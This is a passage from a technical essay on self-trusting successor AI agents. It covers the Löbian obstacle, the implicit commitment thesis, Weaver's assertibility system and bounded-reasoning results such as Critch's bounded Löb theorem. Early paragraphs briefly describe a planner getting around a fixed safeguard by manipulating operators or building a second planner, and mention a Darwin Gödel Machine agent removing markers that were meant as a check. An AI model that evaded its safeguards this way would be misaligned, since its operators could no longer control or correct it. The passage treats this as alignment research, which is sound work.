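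A more practical weakness of a fixed top level is that the rest of the system may find a way around it. Demski and colleagues point out that a highly capable system must have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating people. A planner that cannot alter the gate checker might persuade the dam's operators to replace it, or write a second planner on another computer. Keeping the top level's code unchanged would not prevent either. The designers would still need some reason to trust that the planner, whose actions they cannot predict, would not want to do these things.

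Competition may also make designers reluctant to leave any part fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit their own self-modification procedure, and reports that such systems improve in several domains. A fixed top level cannot get better at judging changes, so it will eventually be assessing work it cannot properly evaluate.

### Proofs have become easier to find

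A simpler objection to proof-based agents in 2013 was that proofs about large systems took too much human work. The proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel meets its specification, completed in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. In 2016, Soares reported that follow-up work on Fallenstein and Kumar's prover was going slowly because HOL itself needed further development.

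That objection is now much weaker. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs of VP ≠ VNP written by AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. The theorem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. A machine that can find such proofs might well be able to prove that a new scheduler for the dam's gates never opens them all at once.

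Demski told the commenter Towards_Keeperhood that AI could be useful for work on tiling if it were "less liable to confabulate fake proofs". A proof checker can reject fake proofs once someone has stated the theorem in a formal language, but stating it may be most of the work. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski asks for people to develop new decision theories as well as prove tiling theorems about them, and a checker cannot verify that a decision theory describes the kind of agent they had in mind.

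Better provers do not remove the Löbian obstacle either. Engineers already get round many limits on what they can prove by writing programs that are easy to analyse. This works when a proof exists for a suitable program but is hard to find. But if the parent's theory is consistent, no proof of its whole soundness step exists. A faster search would help the parent check particular actions, but would not let it endorse all its successor's future conclusions in advance.

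Mathematicians agreed on what VP ≠ VNP meant decades before anyone proved it, but nobody has a comparable definition of a safe successor. For the dam, "the water stays below this level" is easy to write down, but proving it also requires accurate assumptions about rainfall, the gates and the people who operate them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment, requiring a proof that the markers were still in place would have stopped the agent from removing them, but someone would first have had to realise that the markers needed protecting.

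## Does accepting a method of reasoning commit one to its soundness?

A mathematician who used Peano arithmetic every day but declined to say that its theorems were true would seem odd. The Löbian obstacle puts a proof-based parent in this position, because it acts on whatever it proves in T but cannot conclude that whatever T proves is true. If a rational agent that accepts a theory must also accept that the theory is sound, then any ideal reasoner that believes only the theorems of one fixed theory lacks a belief it ought to have, and the obstacle is a defect in the ideal. If it need not, the parent may only be properly modest.

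The philosopher Walter Dean called the first view the *implicit commitment thesis*. According to *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022), the thesis is that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory T is also committed to some statements that do not follow from them, usually taken to be the soundness claims for T. The thesis requires anyone who accepts T to accept a stronger theory, T plus the soundness claims for T, and then to do the same for that theory. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because T does not have to prove its own soundness.

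### The case for commitment

Alan Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939, and Solomon Feferman later used them to find out how much mathematics is implicit in accepting a starting theory. Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, describe how Feferman eventually replaced the sequence with a single construction, the *reflective closure*. It adds the words "true" and "false" to the theory, with axioms that let a sentence about its own truth be neither true nor false. One can then prove the starting theory sound by induction on the length of a proof, since its axioms are true and its rules lead only from truths to truths. This argument applies induction to the word "true", which the original theory did not contain, and Feferman's construction allows that because it treats induction as open to new vocabulary.

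Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai derive the commitment without mentioning truth. Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, start from two principles:

- *Invariance*: if a simple procedure turns every proof from one set of axioms into a proof from a second set, then whoever accepts the second set has all the commitments that come with the first.
- *Axiomatic reflection*: if basic arithmetic shows that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of your theory, you are committed to "φ(n) for every n".

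Suppose you accept a theory T. For any formula φ, let R(p, n) be the claim "if p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)".

1. T proves R(p, n) for each particular p and n. If p codes such a proof, T can follow it to φ(n). Otherwise, T can check that p does not, and the claim holds because its condition is false.
2. Let T′ be basic arithmetic with all the claims R(p, n) as extra axioms. By line 1, a simple procedure turns proofs in T′ into proofs in T, so by invariance you have all the commitments of T′.
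3. Basic arithmetic shows that every R(p, n) is an axiom of T′. By axiomatic reflection, you are committed to R(p, n) for all p and n.
4. You are therefore committed to the claim that, for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n).

This is the soundness step the parent was missing. Neither principle is strong alone. Invariance holds even for an agent committed only to the theorems of its theory, and axiomatic reflection adds nothing to Peano arithmetic in its usual form. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, extend the result to theories not about numbers. Sceptics can still reject one of the principles, but they then have to say which one and why.

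Brauer argues from certainty instead. To doubt the soundness claim "if T proves φ, then φ", you need a plausible scenario in which T proves φ but φ is false, and in that scenario one of T's axioms would also have to be false. So if you have no mathematical grounds for doubting the axioms, you have none for doubting the soundness claim either.

This argument does not extend easily to beliefs held with less than certainty. Brauer points out that a version for ordinary justified belief would imply that nobody can justifiably believe an inconsistent theory. Yet Gottlob Frege surely had good reasons to believe the system in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

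Other defenders don't require certainty. Leon Horsten holds that people who accept a theory are entitled to believe it is sound, much as they are entitled to trust their eyesight without first proving that it works. Cezary Cieśliński starts from what someone who accepts the theory should find believable. *Reflecting on believability* examines this approach.

### Weaver's challenge

Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005) raises a more general difficulty for any attempt to say exactly what a rational agent can accept. If we could show that the agent would accept each statement in some set, the agent should be able to see this too, accept them all together, and also assert that the set is consistent. The set was therefore not a complete list of what the agent would accept.

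Weaver disputed the standard claim that *predicativists*, who accept only sets built up from things already defined, can establish every ordinal below a certain ordinal Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself. Feferman's reflective closure of Peano arithmetic also stops at Γ₀. A sequence of smaller ordinals γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … leads up to Γ₀, and the argument for moving from each to the next is essentially the same. Predicativists accept induction, so Weaver thinks they should conclude that every γₙ is legitimate, and therefore that Γ₀ is. Defenders of the claim reply that predicativists can take each step when they come to it but cannot endorse all the steps in advance. The parent is in a similar position with its successor's future proofs.

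Weaver allows that an agent might escape the challenge if it cannot recognise the set, or if its language cannot express the set's consistency. Neither exception seems to apply to a machine that reads its own source code. But a consistent machine that accepts exactly the theorems of one theory cannot go beyond that theory, however well it understands its code, so no such machine can be rational by Weaver's standard. This could be a reason to reject the standard, or to think that an ideal reasoner must be able to change its theory.

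An agent cannot fully escape the difficulty by changing theories. Brauer shows that nobody can be mathematically certain that a computable list of axioms yields all and only the mathematically certain truths. Anyone certain of this could also be certain that the list was consistent, but the list does not yield its own consistency. To approve every future extension of its successor's theory, a parent would need a rule for which extensions to allow. If a program could list everything the rule permits, the parent would have to trust that whole list and would face the same problem again.

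### A system that endorses its own theorems

In 2013 Weaver proposed a system that endorses all its own theorems, though without calling them true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* adds a predicate to Peano arithmetic for sentences that are *assertible*, meaning that a perfect rational justification for them exists. If we write Aφ for "φ is assertible", the main principles are:

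- φ → Aφ.
- A(φ → ψ) → (Aφ → Aψ).
- If φ(n) is assertible for every n, then so is "φ(n) for every n".
- All the system's other axioms are assertible.

The system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. The last principle covers every axiom except itself, and the first principle covers that one. By the second principle, whatever follows from assertible sentences is assertible. So by induction on the length of a proof, the system proves

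□φ → Aφ

for all φ at once, where □ means provability in this same system. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each n, it can prove that n does not code a contradiction, and the third principle turns these separate results into a general one.

Weaver gives up the step from "assertible" to "true", Aφ → φ, because it would make the system inconsistent. The problem arises with a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬AL. If L were true, the first principle, φ → Aφ, would make it assertible, which contradicts L. So the system proves ¬L. With AL → L, it would also prove ¬AL, which is equivalent to L. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, because with it the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

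Weaver makes assertibility useful by adding a rule that if φ would permit an action, so does Aφ. Suppose an assistant tells the dam controller that it has proved that closing the third gate is safe. The controller can infer that this claim is assertible and close the gate without checking the proof.

However, the system cannot rule out that *every* sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1, because its principles would all still hold in that case. Weaver proves, working outside the system, that if the original arithmetical axioms are true, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. If the programmers had started from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the system would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the rule would then permit anything. The controller's confidence therefore comes from a rule that its programmers gave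 it. They may have had good reason to, but the controller has not established that its theory is sound.

Successors that act for themselves need a further device. Weaver's first agent acts if it can prove that success is assertible κ₁ times over, the second if it can prove this κ₂ times over, and so on, with

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, …

If the second agent proves that success is assertible κ₂ times over, the first can add one more "assertible" and reach κ₁. Every agent can therefore approve the next. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because the numbers would have to decrease forever. But any finite number of the equations can be satisfied at once, so they do not produce a contradiction. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution.

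### Accepting arithmetic and nothing more

Dean argues against the thesis by giving examples of people who seem to reasonably accept a theory without accepting that it is sound. He calls a theory *epistemically stable* if there is a coherent reason to accept it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept more than its theorems. Nicolai and Piazza discuss his two main examples.

*Finitism* accepts only reasoning about finite objects constructed step by step. William Tait identifies it with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than Peano arithmetic. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that adding soundness claims to an even weaker theory yields all the induction in Peano arithmetic. If finitists were committed to those claims, they would be committed to mathematics that finitism, as Tait defines it, rejects.

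Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that Peano arithmetic captures exactly the truths that people can perceive from their grasp of the whole numbers. On this view, Goodstein's theorem is not part of arithmetic proper because it depends on hidden ideas about infinity. The soundness claims for Peano arithmetic also depend on such ideas, because they are equivalent to a principle of induction along infinite ordinals.

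Brauer replies that Tait's finitists accept each axiom separately but cannot grasp the theory as a whole, because they have no general concept of a function, so the thesis does not apply to them. In response to Isaacson, Brauer concedes that an intelligent animal might understand the numbers without having the concept of a proof, and would then not be committed to soundness. Neither exception applies to a parent machine, which must have a complete description of its successor's theory and understand what a proof is. Łełyk and Nicolai go further, arguing that no theory is epistemically stable in Dean's sense, because any coherent reason for accepting the axioms is also a reason to accept the soundness claims.

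Nicolai and Piazza propose a compromise in which everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a small *semantic core*, including the claim that its axioms are true, but further commitments depend on why they accept it. The core alone proves no new arithmetic, so it would not give the parent its soundness step. A parent might also treat its theory as a useful instrument without believing it. Castaldo and Głowacki argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* (2024) that this also brings commitments, but weaker ones.

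In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) raises a different objection, that the thesis can lead from a reasonable theory to a contradiction. One of his examples adds a truth predicate to Peano arithmetic, with natural rules such as "the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not". This theory proves no new arithmetical theorems. We can then add the claim that everything the theory proves is true, and do the same for each new theory that results. After any finite number of rounds, the arithmetical theorems are all still true. But the theory that combines all these rounds is ω-inconsistent, and adding the claim that its theorems are true makes it inconsistent outright.

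Halbach grants that a defender could call the starting theory unreasonable. The example also depends on a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it, so it does not show that the soundness claims for plain arithmetic are dangerous. But Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion": people who accept a theory quickly accept a theory of truth as well, use it to sketch a soundness proof, and then forget that they added anything. This fairly describes Feferman's route, which has to extend induction to sentences containing the word "true". It fits Łełyk and Nicolai's route less clearly, because theirs uses no truth predicate, though a sceptic could say that axiomatic reflection is the added resource.

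### Should a reasoner expect to be wrong somewhere?

David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) gives a more everyday reason for modesty. An author believes every claim in a book but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. If the book makes a thousand independent claims and the author gives each a probability of 0.999, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37. A thousand rewrites that each carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure have the same chance of all succeeding. It seems reasonable to believe each claim without believing that all of them are true. Similarly, a parent could perhaps accept every theorem of T without accepting that T is sound.

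The comparison fails because the theorems' chances of being false are not independent. If the axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them. Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory that Brauer uses as an example, has seven axioms. If you give each a probability of at least 0.999, the chance that any of them is false is at most 0.007, so the probability that all the theorems are true is at least 0.993, however many theorems you consider.

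Peano arithmetic is a harder case because it has infinitely many induction axioms. If someone had an independent doubt of one in a thousand about each, the probability that they are all true would be zero. But people accept these axioms because they accept a general idea about whole numbers that implies all of them. Their doubts are therefore mostly about that idea and do not add up like doubts about separate facts in a book.

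The paradox does apply to mistakes in carrying out proofs. If a checker has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting each of a thousand faulty proofs, it will probably accept at least one. This is a reason to doubt the checker, but it has no bearing on whether what T actually proves is true. Checking each proof twice may largely solve the problem.

The author thinks that the book probably contains an error, but the parent has no such opinion about T. It does not assign probabilities to its axioms, so it cannot express the view that T is 99.3% likely to be sound. An agent that reasons with probabilities can, and a logical inductor's confidence that Peano arithmetic is consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Such an agent can doubt its theory and still rely on it. This suggests that the parent's trouble comes from having to either prove a claim or ignore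 it, and that an agent can doubt T without facing the obstacle.

### What would decide the question

The answer depends largely on whether a rational agent can accept every case of a claim, know that it does, and still not be committed to the general claim. Dean's finitist and Brauer's intelligent animal avoid the commitment because they lack some concept. To defend modesty for a machine that understands its own theory, a sceptic would need an example of an agent that has all the relevant concepts and still has good reason to reject invariance or axiomatic reflection.

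A mathematical discovery could also count heavily against the thesis. Halbach is looking for a natural theory that becomes inconsistent only after many rounds of adding ordinary soundness claims, without using a truth predicate. Contrived examples are easy to make, but they usually contain an axiom that nobody had good reason to believe. If someone found an example among the theories that mathematicians do have good reason to believe, accepting a theory could not in general commit anyone to an endless series of claims about its soundness. It might still commit them to the first claim, which is all that a parent building only one successor would need.

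## Do results about ideal reasoners hold for bounded ones?

Most of the results so far assume unlimited proof search or an uncomputable oracle, or hold only in the limit. A real machine has to stop searching eventually. That limit might let it avoid the Löbian obstacle, since Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but it might also remove the guarantees that made self-trust reasonable.

### Proofs of limited length

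Let □ₖφ mean that T proves φ in at most k characters. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for this restricted kind of provability. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019), presents it as a result about systems with limited resources, such as theorem provers and formal verification software. It concerns a statement φ(k) that may mention the limit k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives it in this form:

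If T proves that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some number, then for every large enough k, T proves φ(k) in at most k characters.

Löb's original argument allows a proof of the self-referential sentence L to be of any length. The bounded version must track proof length, so it uses a second limit g(k), much smaller than k, and a statement L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then φ(k)".

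1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. T can extend it to a proof of φ(k) by adding a check that the first proof is valid. If k is large, the result still fits within k characters.
2. By the theorem's assumption, φ(k) is then true.
3. So L(k) holds for every large k. Steps 1 and 2 form a single proof of this, and its length does not depend on k.
4. To prove L(k) for a particular k, T only has to insert that number into the general proof. This adds little, because a million has 20 binary digits and a billion has 30.
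5. For large k, L(k) therefore has a proof of at most g(k) characters. By steps 1 and 2, φ(k) is true. This whole argument is again a single proof for all large k, so φ(k) has a proof well within the limit.

Step 4 has no counterpart in the original. Because this step adds so few characters, Critch could show that the limit on the search need only grow faster than roughly the logarithm of k. Critch assumed four things about how efficiently the proof system handles long proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves the theorem without these assumptions for a system that extends Peano arithmetic and writes numbers in binary.

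Suppose that the dam controller and its successor both ignore proofs of more than k characters. To approve the successor, the controller needs to know that if a proof of at most k characters shows that opening every gate is safe, then it is safe. If the controller had a general argument for this that worked for every large k, T would prove that opening every gate is safe. T proves only truths, and opening every gate is not safe, so there is no such argument.

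A parent could still try to establish the claim for one particular limit by checking every string of up to k characters and confirming that none is a proof that opening every gate is safe. But with 50 symbols and a limit of only 100 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings, and the parent would be doing all the successor's thinking in advance. In the 1980s, the logician Pavel Pudlák found a much shorter way for T to prove that it has no contradiction of up to n characters. The length of his proof grows only like a fixed power of n, and the same method works for soundness claims. But Pudlák and Harvey Friedman also showed that the length must grow at least as fast as some smaller power of n. A parent with a fixed limit can therefore vouch for a successor whose limit is short enough. It can't vouch for one that searches much further than it does, which is the same defect the chain of weaker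 theories had.

The theorem also affects what bounded programs do. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate. Critch proved that they both cooperate if k is large enough, even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that such odd behaviour does not result from infinite computing power. The theorem may not apply to a program with a very small k, but only because the program stops before completing the argument.

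### What an observer can see and the system cannot

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related limit that applies at a definite time. Let A be a program that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether another program stops within T steps, and whose "yes" and "no" answers are always right. Suppose a program P runs A on P's own code, stops if A answers "no", and otherwise runs forever. A quick "yes" or "no" about P would be wrong, so A must answer "don't know" unless it takes nearly T steps.

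An observer who trusts A to be accurate can see that this program will not stop within T steps. If T is a billion, A needs nearly a billion steps to establish what the observer can prove in a few lines. The observer's proof relies on the premise that A is accurate, and A would make that premise false by acting on it too soon.

### Learning what an option is worth

A bounded proof search either succeeds or gives no answer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could instead use a logical inductor's prices, which express degrees of confidence before any proof is available. But a logical inductor makes no decisions, so *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets requirements for choices directly.

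Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The theory does not assume that there is any fact about what the other options would have paid. The agent considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. It must meet two requirements:

- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
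- *Testing*: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must sometimes follow its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of what was promised by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the envelope bet takes place every day with a new digit of π, and winning the hundred pounds counts as a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends letting the friend choose and promises a reward of 1. Following it always earns that reward, so no test can discredit it, and the agent may estimate less than 1 on only finitely many days. Since the agent's estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it must win almost every day. If it cannot predict the digits itself, it can do this only by learning to trust the friend, who is a better reasoner, to choose.

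A bounded agent can rely on a stronger machine even if that machine sometimes makes mistakes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option's rewards average μ and look random to an agent with limited computing time, the agent will earn at least μ on average in the limit. For example, if a stronger machine's decisions earn 0.8 on average, in a pattern the agent cannot predict, the agent's average reward in the limit will be at least 0.8. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, but the stronger machine can be far more powerful than either.

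The requirements also deal with a paradox of self-reference. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that was going to choose A would know that B pays 1, and would choose B instead. If it was going to choose B, it would know that B pays 0, and would choose A. An agent that meets the two requirements learns to choose A and expect 0.5, because B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

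However, the agent considers only the reward from the present decision, not its effect on later ones. It also needs many similar decisions to learn from, so the theory does not help a parent that builds one successor and sees the results years later. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory could tell an agent how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

### How long is the long run?

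*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that the theory of logical induction gave no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need for various tasks. The algorithm in the 2023 theory does provide one guarantee for finite times. In every round, the hypotheses bid in an auction, and none can bid more than it owns. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays what it promised, and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

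Since no hypothesis can go into debt, the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the hypotheses' total allowance. If that allowance is √T after T rounds, the average overestimation is at most 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

But the agent can make accurate estimates and still choose badly. Suppose hypothesis 1 gets half of the total allowance, hypothesis 2 a quarter, and so on. If the others keep outbidding hypothesis 20, it needs about 275 billion rounds to save enough for a bid of 0.5, even if its advice is excellent, which is about 8,700 years at one decision a second.

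More generally, when a guarantee holds only in the limit, an agent may be unable to tell when its answer is final. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) considers agents that may revise each answer many times but eventually stop revising. For instance, an agent can guess that a program will run forever and change its answer if the program stops. It will end up with the right answer about every program, but it cannot in general compute when it has made its last revision. If it could, it could solve the halting problem by waiting until then. A practical rule such as "stop after several unchanged scores" turns the agent back into an ordinary program with the ordinary limits. The same problem affects reflective oracles that a program can only approximate in the limit.

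A weaker oracle might avoid this. The post *resource limited reflective oracles* proposes one that covers only programs with a limited running time. The obvious version fails because a program could query the oracle about a copy of itself with a much longer limit, which could do the same, and so on. The post therefore lets a program query the oracle only about programs whose limits are no longer than its own. This leaves finitely many relevant queries, so a program can compute the oracle. But the post calls its results very preliminary, and a commenter points out that the proof that such oracles exist is not yet rigorous. The oracle could also solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no known program can solve all such problems quickly.

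In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed looking for the program that does best within the machine's limits, a standard that does not depend on the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that such programs are generally hard to design, and that the designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent. A parent that builds its own successor is the designer, so it still faces the original problem under this standard.

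### Is it better to be closer to the ideal?

If bounded reasoners cannot meet an ideal standard, perhaps they should get as close to it as they can. Staffel (2018) argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Staffel measures irrationality by the distance from a person's probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability.

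Suppose an engineer gives "the bridge is safe" a probability of 0.9 and "the bridge is not safe" a probability of 0.3. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The nearest pair that obeys the laws of probability is 0.8 and 0.2. The table uses the squared-distance score from Caie's argument, so lower scores are better.

| Probability for "safe" | Probability for "not safe" | Squared distance from obeying the laws | Score if safe | Score if not safe |
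|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Moving from the first row to the second improves the engineer's score by 0.02 whether or not the bridge is safe, and moving part of the way also helps in both cases. But the probabilities in the third row are also fully consistent, and they score much worse than the first row if the bridge is safe. So people become more accurate by moving straight towards the nearest consistent probabilities, but they can still be less accurate than someone whose probabilities are less consistent.

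Staffel adds that such a move reduces the amount a bookmaker could be sure to win. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, accepts the general strategy but thinks it needs a small change. Probabilities that are harder to exploit do not necessarily lead to good decisions, so Konek measures their value for decisions with scoring rules instead.

Mathematical questions are harder for this approach. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Staffel's book, observes that most people would give an unproven theorem a probability of 0.5, and questions whether this is irrational. An ideal reasoner would give it 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 brings a person closer to the ideal if the statement is true, but further away if it is false. Someone without a proof cannot tell which, so the advice to get closer is useless to them.

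*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr, 2021) defends the study of ideal reasoners but denies that the second-best option must be the one closest to the best. In one of Carr's examples, a library requires people to return books on time, and to pay a fine if they are late. In another, Fictional Lagrange jumps straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is a sum of four squares. An ideal reasoner would be certain of this theorem, but most people would call the jump irrational.

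Carr explains this by saying that people can learn from one another's testimony only if they share a manageable set of rules for reasoning. They settle on these rules partly by convention, whereas Carr thinks ideal standards do not depend on convention or context. Fallenstein and Soares's verifier treats its suggester much as people treat Fictional Lagrange, rejecting even a true claim if it comes without a proof the verifier can check.

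*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues, in reply to Carr, that researchers cannot establish robust standards by studying idealised reasoners alone, and that they also have to confirm that the central results hold in other contexts.

### Which results survive

Critch's theorem confirms that the Löbian obstacle also applies to bounded reasoners. The main ways around it work for them too, for a simpler reason. A successor that accepts only short proofs never accepts one that an unlimited successor would reject, so if a parent can show that everything the unlimited successor might do is safe, the same argument covers the limited one. This applies to Fallenstein's truthful sequence and to parametric polymorphism, provided the parent's own limit on proof length lets it write out the argument. The limited successor may, however, find fewer useful actions.

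Agents that share a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, but Oesterheld and colleagues' agents need not. Two of them can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself by sticking to one action. One such pattern is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is not an equilibrium.

Impossibility results often carry over to bounded reasoners because they need only one troublesome sentence or program, and a short one may be enough, whereas a guarantee of good judgement has to cover every question the agent might face. The theorems about logical induction and bounded inductive rationality do not establish how soon an agent's trust in a better reasoner becomes reliable. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether they can strengthen their requirements to make an agent's estimates consistent with one another, as a logical inductor's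 are in the limit. Without that consistency, an agent might learn whom to rely on for each kind of decision but still have conflicting estimates when a new decision combines several kinds.
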